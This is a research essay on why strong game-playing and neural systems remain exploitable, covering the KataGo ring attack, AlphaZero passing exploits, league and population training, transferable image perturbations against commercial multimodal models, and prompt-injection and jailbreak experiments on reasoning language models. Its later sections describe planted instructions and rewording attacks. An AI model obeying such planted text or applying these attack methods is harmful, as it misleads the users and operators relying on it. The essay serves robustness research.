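A two-move game is enough to show this. Player A can stop, which scores 0, or continue. If A continues, player B can choose a reply that gives A −1 or one that gives A +1, so with perfect play A stops.

Suppose one network plays both sides. It correctly estimates that continuing loses for A, but its policy for B prefers the wrong reply. A stops in every training game, so B never has to reply and nothing corrects the error. The network's predictions also match the results, so the training record doesn't reveal the error. An outside opponent who plays A and continues gains 1 point. The opponent gains nothing when playing B, so the network's exploitability, averaged over the two sides, is ½.

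Developers usually add some randomness to self-play moves, so A would sometimes continue. But a trap may need several unlikely moves in a row. If it needs five, each with a 5% chance, all five would occur in about three of every 10 million games, or roughly 33 of the 106 million training games KataGo's project has generated. Rings may be more frequent, since many different sequences of moves lead to one.

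Tseng and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in Go. After a transformer engine also turned out to misjudge rings, they named self-play as a likely remaining cause. Playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration, and the engine may settle on a way of judging groups that works only in the games it tends to play.

However, Ju and colleagues' convolutional network misjudged rings after training only on human games, where dangerous rings are also rare. The two-move game is therefore best understood as one way that sparse training coverage arises and persists, rather than a rival explanation.

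### Learning to beat AlphaZero

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues found a real case that resembles the two-move game in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They trained their own version of AlphaZero to play Go, froze it, and trained an exploiter whose search predicted AlphaZero's replies using AlphaZero's own policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the exploiter won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

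The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both players passed. AlphaZero had predicted a win but lost because the exploiter's dead stones still counted. KataGo lost to Wang and colleagues' earliest attacker in much the same way.

AlphaZero's policy gave passing such a low probability that the search did not explore it until the very end of the game. Its network then rated passing as a certain win. In one position, a longer search lowered this estimate to 0.23, but by then passing had received so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of training, and later forgot that passing there loses. In the two-move game, B could likewise learn the right reply early and forget it once A stopped continuing.

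Timbers and colleagues compare the exploit to a picture of pure noise that a classifier labels as a dog, rather than to a picture of a dog that it labels as a car. By that comparison, the exploit is closer to a gap in training coverage than to the noisy panda, which still looks like an ordinary photograph.

In chess, their exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero trained for 50,000 steps but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Its failure against the later versions is weak evidence that they were robust, because it started from random weights and never beat them, so it had no wins to learn from.

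### What poker adds

Some poker games are small enough that researchers can calculate exactly how much an agent would lose to a best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent for 100,000 games. A best response won a total of 4.78 against this agent over the two seats, slightly more than the 4.74 a best response would win against an agent that acts at random.

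They also tested a policy computed by a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays against itself repeatedly and shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better. Its exploitability was only about 0.00001, so self-play does not always leave a weakness. This policy beat the other agent by 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response to that agent would have won. We may therefore learn little from a match between two agents about how exploitable the loser is, and nothing about how exploitable the winner is.

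No-limit Texas hold'em is far too large to calculate exactly how much a bot could lose, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used a short search to find a lower bound. Every bot it tested, including those that finished second and third in that year's computer poker competition, could lose substantially more than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses an average of 0.75 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Bots that treated similar hands as identical could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand.

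These losses came largely from simplifying the game. A bot that treats two hands as the same is over-invariant, and an exploiter can look for situations where the difference between the hands matters. Bots that kept the hands separate could consider only very few bet sizes, and an exploiter could use that limit against them too.

### Should a weak player be able to beat KataGo?

KataGo beats professionals but loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat, which makes a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect few such cycles among strong players. It compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how common these cycles are at that level. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards perfect play.

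"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proved that Go contains a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Each player can encode a number in the order in which it fills its own half of the board. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode at least 1,000 binary digits. Each strategy in the cycle encodes its own number this way, decodes its opponent's, and looks up in a fixed table which of them should resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including this cycle. But these strategies all play Go very badly, because they spend the opening sending messages.

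The evidence that circles become rare near the top comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying how deeply a program searched. They found the spinning-top shape in every real game they tested, including Go on a 3 × 3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against this picture. The attack contradicts the simplest version, in which strategies form layers and every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. In that version, all members of a circle must share a layer, so KataGo would be in the same layer as amateurs. But a looser version requires only that a stronger group does at least as well overall as a weaker one, so a player in the weaker group can still beat one in the stronger group.

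The experiments were unlikely to reveal such upsets, because none of the sampled players had trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may find weak strategies that still beat their target, and they cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Ordinary strong players may therefore rank in a nearly consistent order even though each has a weakness that a much weaker player could exploit.

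### Training against more kinds of opponent

If self-play leaves gaps because the opponent is too similar to the learner, a wider range of opponents should help. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learners that had to beat a population of opponents on average. With small populations, the learners kept cycling through the same strategies, but with populations above a critical size, they reached the best strategies in almost every real game tested.

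Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds such a population step by step. It computes the equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population. With exact best responses, exploitability would eventually fall to zero, though possibly very slowly.

League training, developed for the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, also trains opponents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a version in which the main agent mostly plays opponents it has trouble beating. An exploiter starts from scratch in each generation, trains only against the newest main agent, and then joins the pool of opponents. In the two-move game, an exploiter would discover that continuing wins, and the main agent would have to learn B's correct reply.

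Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler kind of population training in Laser Tag, a game in which two agents on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. An attacker needed, on average, fewer than 15 million steps to outperform an agent trained by self-play for 25 million. It needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents. But attackers eventually outperformed these agents too. Training 80 opponents alongside the main agent also took 81 times as many steps in total. Attackers that kept training against the self-play agents got worse, so part of the difference may reflect how stable the attack was.

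*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting video games, tested PSRO, league training and independent training against newly trained exploiters. In independent training, two agents learn by playing each other. The table gives separate results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Rating (left / right) | Exploiter's success rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
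| Single-player | Not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced much stronger agents than independent training did, but they were almost as easy to exploit. *FightLadder* concludes that PSRO and leagues can improve robustness, but the improvement is very limited, since exploiters still win about nine games in ten.

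In *VGC-Bench* (2025), exploiters learned to win nearly every game against each of four Pokémon agents within 3 million steps. One of these agents had trained by fictitious play and won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong human players also learned to beat this agent after enough games.

### Aiming for equilibrium

Another approach keeps self-play but changes how the policy learns. In magnetic mirror descent, each update chooses the policy π that maximises

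average value − α · D(π, ρ) − (1/η) · D(π, π_t)

where D measures the difference between two policies, ρ is a fixed reference policy and π_t is the current one. The last term limits the size of each step. If ρ chooses evenly among all actions, the middle term keeps every action in use, a form of regularisation.

In the two-move game, suppose B replies correctly, so A loses one point by continuing. With α = 0.2, A would still continue about once in 150 games, letting B practise its reply. With α = 0.05, A would continue only about once in 500 million games. Regularisation therefore protects rare skills much less once training has reduced α.

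This approach has theoretical support. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a related method gets close to a regularised equilibrium at some point during self-play.

Rudolph and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Neither PSRO, nor a neural version of fictitious play, nor the method behind DeepNash (a program for the board game Stratego) outperformed ordinary self-play with well-chosen regularisation. This is good evidence against blaming self-play itself. But four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play. Training can also cover a far larger share of these games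 than of Go.

For large games, most of the evidence comes from matches. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash, which trained only to reach an equilibrium, won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing bots. DeepNash also reached third place among expert players on the Gravon platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

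*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego agent trained with regularisation that is strong early on and weaker later. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

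Plain self-play can also produce superhuman agents in games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for an online strategy game only against its current self. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players. The final agent used a running average of the network's weights from recent training, which played better than the latest weights alone. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average preserves skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, averaging may reduce the kind of forgetting that Timbers and colleagues suspected in AlphaZero.

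But none of these matches involved an opponent trained to exploit the finished agent. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many players had used it for practice and analysis, before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against it. Twenty games against one expert, even a brilliant one, are a much weaker test than those years of public use.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned only about 0.25 units per round against Solly's later versions. This is encouraging, but they used small networks, and a stronger exploiter might earn more.

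For Go, Wang and colleagues suggested trying PSRO, leagues, population training and regularised methods. The nine rounds of attack and defence resembled a league with one exploiter at a time, and KataGo was still vulnerable to new rings afterwards. A full league might do better, but the results from *FightLadder* give little reason to expect it to remove the problem.

### Is adversarial training a kind of self-play?

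Ordinary classifier training has no opponent, so self-play can't be the cause that KataGo and GoogLeNet share. Adversarial training, however, turns classification into a game between the network's weights θ and the noise d:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Czempin and Gleave liken self-play to adversarial training because both train a system against an opponent optimized to make it fail. One might therefore expect self-play agents to be robust already.

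Adversarial training and self-play both have the form of a zero-sum game, but only adversarial training includes a search for hidden errors. Its attack uses the classifier's current weights to search directly for noise that makes the classifier fail. In self-play, the opponent is the same network, and it tries to play well by its own estimates rather than to find its own mistakes. In the two-move game, an attacker of the kind used on classifiers would try continuing and find B's error, but a self-play opponent that estimated continuing would lose would stop.

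### Why not both?

Wang and colleagues' team asked, in a LessWrong discussion that included Wu, whether convolutional networks or AlphaZero-style training caused the ring weakness. Another participant replied, "Why not both?" A network might be unable to learn to recognise rings in general, but able to learn to avoid them in one corner of the board. An exploiter could then build rings in the top left until the network learned to avoid them there, and then move to the top right. The network would learn to avoid those and forget the top left, and the cycle would continue around the four corners forever. The network couldn't escape the cycle by never forming rings anywhere, because it couldn't win at Go that way.

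In this account, the network generalises too poorly to learn the best response, and training against an opponent then makes it cycle through inferior ones. The weakness requires both, because the cycling would stop if the network learned a defence that worked for rings in general, or if it retained its defences for all four corners.

In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the networks generalised poorly from one kind of ring to the next but did not forget the earlier kinds, which supports only half of this explanation. Networks can generalise poorly without an opponent, so classifiers could have the same weakness.

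## Do transfer and extra computation tell the causes apart?

KataGo's trouble with rings and GoogLeNet's trouble with noise could both come from poor generalisation, or they could have unrelated causes. Researchers can compare the failures by trying an attack on systems it wasn't built for, and by giving the attacked system more computation before it acts.

If both failures come from what networks learn from similar data, both attacks should transfer between similarly trained networks. If they have separate causes, one might transfer widely while the other depends on chance details of one network's weights.

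### From KataGo to other engines

Wang and colleagues ran their ring attacker, without retraining, against two other self-play engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Both had enough search to play at a superhuman level (up to 40,000 visits for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo). The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these engines, so the attack clearly transfers to some extent, but its win rate is far below the 97% it achieves against KataGo.

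A person using the same idea did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, played against several bots without computer help, and the project's site lists his results on a page called *Human games*. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot on the KGS server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits.

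Pelrine won even after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine's encirclement in that game had so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved its ring of stones. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

David Wu explains the gap between Pelrine and the attacker by saying that the engines share the mistake, but the attacker has memorised how KataGo usually plays. Wu gave Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo test positions with rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo does. The engines differ mainly in which move they choose when many moves seem to win. During the long setup, another engine may choose a move that happens to spoil the trap.

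The attacker therefore gains more from a plan with many flaws that KataGo never finds than from a plan with few flaws. Even when winning, the attacker often makes mistakes that KataGo doesn't punish, so the attacker never learns that they are mistakes. Human players usually close off every escape once they are winning.

Small differences in style between engines could explain the low win rates. Suppose a plan depends on the victim's choice at 100 points in the game, and another engine makes the expected choice 97% of the time. That engine will make all 100 expected choices in about 5% of games (0.97¹⁰⁰).

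A low transfer rate is poor evidence of robustness. The attacker that exploits early passing won nearly every game against the version of KataGo it was training on, but it eventually won only about 22% of games against an earlier version. Yet without search, that earlier version lost every game to a simple program that played random moves. Similarly, the original ring attacker rarely beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer until it had trained against that model.

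### How well do image attacks transfer?

Recent image attacks transfer far more often than the Go attacker does. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs (2026)* tested 1,000 pairs of images, altering one image in each pair so that a model would take it for the other. The attack's success rate averaged 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, none of which has public weights. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment (2026)* reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

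In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples (2026)*, attacks built on several public image models at once worked on commercial systems, even from a screenshot of the altered image. Claude Opus 4.6 compared an image of a woman with its altered copy and answered that they were two different people.

These rates depend heavily on the attack method. On the same five models, the strongest earlier attack averaged about 45% and the new one 66.7%. On one of those models, GPT-5.6-Luna, the new method raised the rate from 25.0% to 55.7%. The rates rose because the new method was better at finding weaknesses the models already shared. Researchers optimised these image attacks for transfer, whereas the Go attacker trained against one engine and had to carry out its plan over hundreds of moves. So the gap between 6.1% and 66.7% doesn't show that image models share more weaknesses than Go engines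 do.

Which models an attack transfers between is more informative than how often it transfers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors? (2026)* found that success depends on the pair of detectors and that attacks transfer better when the two share pretraining. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses (2026)* found that a standard attack transferred well between adversarially trained classifiers, even ones with different designs, but only weakly between other classifiers. Transfer therefore depends a great deal on what the networks learned, as it seems to in Go, where engines with different designs but similar training misjudge the same rings.

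But transfer can't show that two networks make a mistake in the same way. Suppose that one network computes internal numbers h(x) from an input x and then an output g(h(x)). A second network could scramble the internal numbers with a reversible operation Q and undo the scrambling before the output:

g(Q⁻¹(Q(h(x)))) = g(h(x))

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any input attack that works on one works equally well on the other, although their internal numbers may be completely different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer (2025)* uses this argument to explain why noise added to an image transfers between classifiers while noise added to their internal numbers does not. By the same reasoning, a convolutional engine and a transformer could misjudge the same ring through different calculations.

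Both kinds of attack transfer, which counts against either being an accident of one network's weights. But separate mistakes would also transfer if each were common among similarly trained networks. Trying both kinds of attack on the same group of Go engines would better distinguish one cause from several. If the engines that coped best with pointless added stones also coped best with rings, even among engines of equal strength, that would be evidence of a common cause.

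### What does it mean that people can use the Go attack?

Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records, but nobody could paint the panda noise by hand. Part of this difference comes from what the attacker can do. A Go attacker can only place stones, which people can read, whereas an image attacker can adjust every pixel at once. The difference therefore may not show that Go engines have a mistaken concept and classifiers only a numerical flaw.

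Attacks on more robust image models are also easier for people to understand. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked models what shape a football in a picture was, while an attacker altered the picture to get the answer "cube". Noise that left the ball round fooled an ordinary model, but the attack had to make the ball look like a cube to fool a model with extensive adversarial training. So whether people can recognise the idea behind an attack depends partly on which easier attacks the model already resists.

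Whether an attack works on people is a separate question. Tseng and colleagues note that people seem largely unaffected by tiny perturbations, but that research on this continues. They cite *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports that such changes can slightly sway people too. If so, some perturbations contain patterns that are also meaningful to human viewers, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that many attacks use real features of images.

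By contrast, people can use the ring attack but don't fall for it. A novice on the research team beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. This suggests the ring exploits something particular to how the engines judge groups, rather than a faint cue that people also respond to. This difference is one of the few here that favour separate causes, but it is weak evidence because human players and Go engines also learn the game in very different ways.

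### Why does more search help so little?

If the victim's mistake comes from too little computation, more should fix it, but even enormous amounts do not stop the ring attack. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Each win rate comes from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be chance, but both are clearly below the attacker's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits.

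Part of this decline may be a failure of transfer. KataGo chooses different moves when it searches more, and the attacker predicts its moves without simulating that search. KataGo might also form rings less often. To separate these effects from better judgment, the team took ten positions from games won by an earlier attacker, each at KataGo's last chance to save the game. KataGo had played a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

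So search improves KataGo's judgment, but the attacker can respond by setting deeper traps. In games won by the earlier attacker, the ring was captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo missed its last chance, compared with 8.4 moves in games the final attacker won against ten million visits. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

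A few extra moves make such a difference because the search relies on the network's mistaken evaluation and so rarely explores the attacker's strongest replies. If each move the attacker needs gets a tenth of the visits at its point in the tree, one visit in 100 reaches the end of a trap that needs two such moves, but only one in a million reaches the end of a trap that needs six.

Even when the search finds the capture, a few bad results barely lower a move's average value if thousands of other continuations look like wins. The search does better than this calculation suggests because it shifts its visits towards a danger once it has found one, but it may find the danger too late to change its move.

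The other Go exploits are shallower, and less search is enough to correct them. Two passes end the game, so KataGo needs to search only two moves ahead to find the result of passing too soon. The passing attacker stops winning once KataGo uses 32 visits. The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, also becomes less effective faster than the ring attack as search increases.

The amount of search needed to correct a mistake therefore seems to depend largely on how many moves separate it from its consequence. All three exploits could come from the same kind of wrong generalisation and still need very different amounts of search. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* tested pointless added stones only up to 50 visits, which is too few for a fair comparison with the ring attack.

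### Does more reasoning protect language models?

Image classifiers have no tree search, but some newer models that read text and images can use extra computation for written reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1 models reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, without training the models to resist these attacks.

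In the simplest tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where an attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. It could fill the space between the markers with examples of the wrong behaviour, or use another language model to keep rewriting the attack. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also protected a model that read web pages containing planted instructions.

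More reasoning even helped against soft tokens, though enough of them still defeated the model. Soft tokens are lists of numbers that an attacker with access to the weights optimises and feeds to the network in place of words, and they resemble image noise more closely than the other text attacks do. Forty human testers also needed an average of 22.6 attempts to break o1-preview at the highest reasoning level, compared with 11.0 at the lowest.

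Reasoning did little against requests for harmful information that the attacker could reword until they were arguably acceptable. For these requests, the model had no clear rule to apply, however long it reasoned. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference in open models. With more reasoning, one model ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from about 35%, while refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

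Perturbed images were much harder to defend against. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1 on 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. McDonald and colleagues point out that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

A likely reason is that the text attacks leave the arithmetic problem and the instruction to ignore the marked text intact, so the model can return to them. Image noise alters the evidence the answer depends on. *PDA (2026)* similarly reports that longer reasoning gives limited protection to models that read images, and suggests that it may amplify false visual evidence. Extra search in Go is limited in much the same way when it keeps using a mistaken value estimate.

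McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. They had several models classify the 200 images, first directly and then after writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered images, without → with reasoning | Accuracy on perturbed images, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
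| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

The last two models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy can't be compared with the others'. The gains on perturbed images fit the hypothesis, but the differences between models are small. Reasoning raised FARE-LLaVA's accuracy by only three percentage points more than LLaVA's, a difference of six images.

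A before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, gained little from thousands of extra words of reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times but described it as absent, and the model's answer was wrong. The retrained model's reasoning noted the snout 28 times.

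Ring training seems to help KataGo's search in a similar way. In both systems, extra computation helps most when the network's initial output is roughly right.

A single cause would produce this similarity, but so would two unrelated causes that both corrupt a network's initial output. The results are evidence against either failure being due only to too little computation. They also show that extra computation can affect different attacks on the same system very differently, as it does with planted instructions and perturbed images in language models.

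### Are larger models harder to fool?

If adversarial inputs are just ordinary errors that lie nearby, larger and more accurate models should have fewer of them. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness (2025)* found that the failure rate of image models fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But this average covers random noise, masks and natural changes in images, not noise computed to fool a particular model.

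The evidence that larger models are more robust is weaker for attacks optimised against language models. In *Risk Under Pressure (2026)*, breaking larger versions of Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much computation with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but success rates were similar at all three sizes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models (2026)* tested models that score the quality of text. The model with three billion parameters was generally more robust than those with one billion or eight billion. One attack, which inserts sentences into the text, worked better as the models grew.

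So a larger network can be harder to attack and still have the weakness. This fits an explanation based on fragile patterns or thin coverage better than one based on ordinary errors alone. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because a larger network has more room for features but may also learn more of them. The Go results can't decide between these explanations because KataGo's networks of different sizes also differ in how long they trained and how many rings they trained on.

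Size seems to help more when combined with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues cite AdvXL, an image classifier with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on roughly five billion examples. It classified 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, more than ten percentage points above earlier results.
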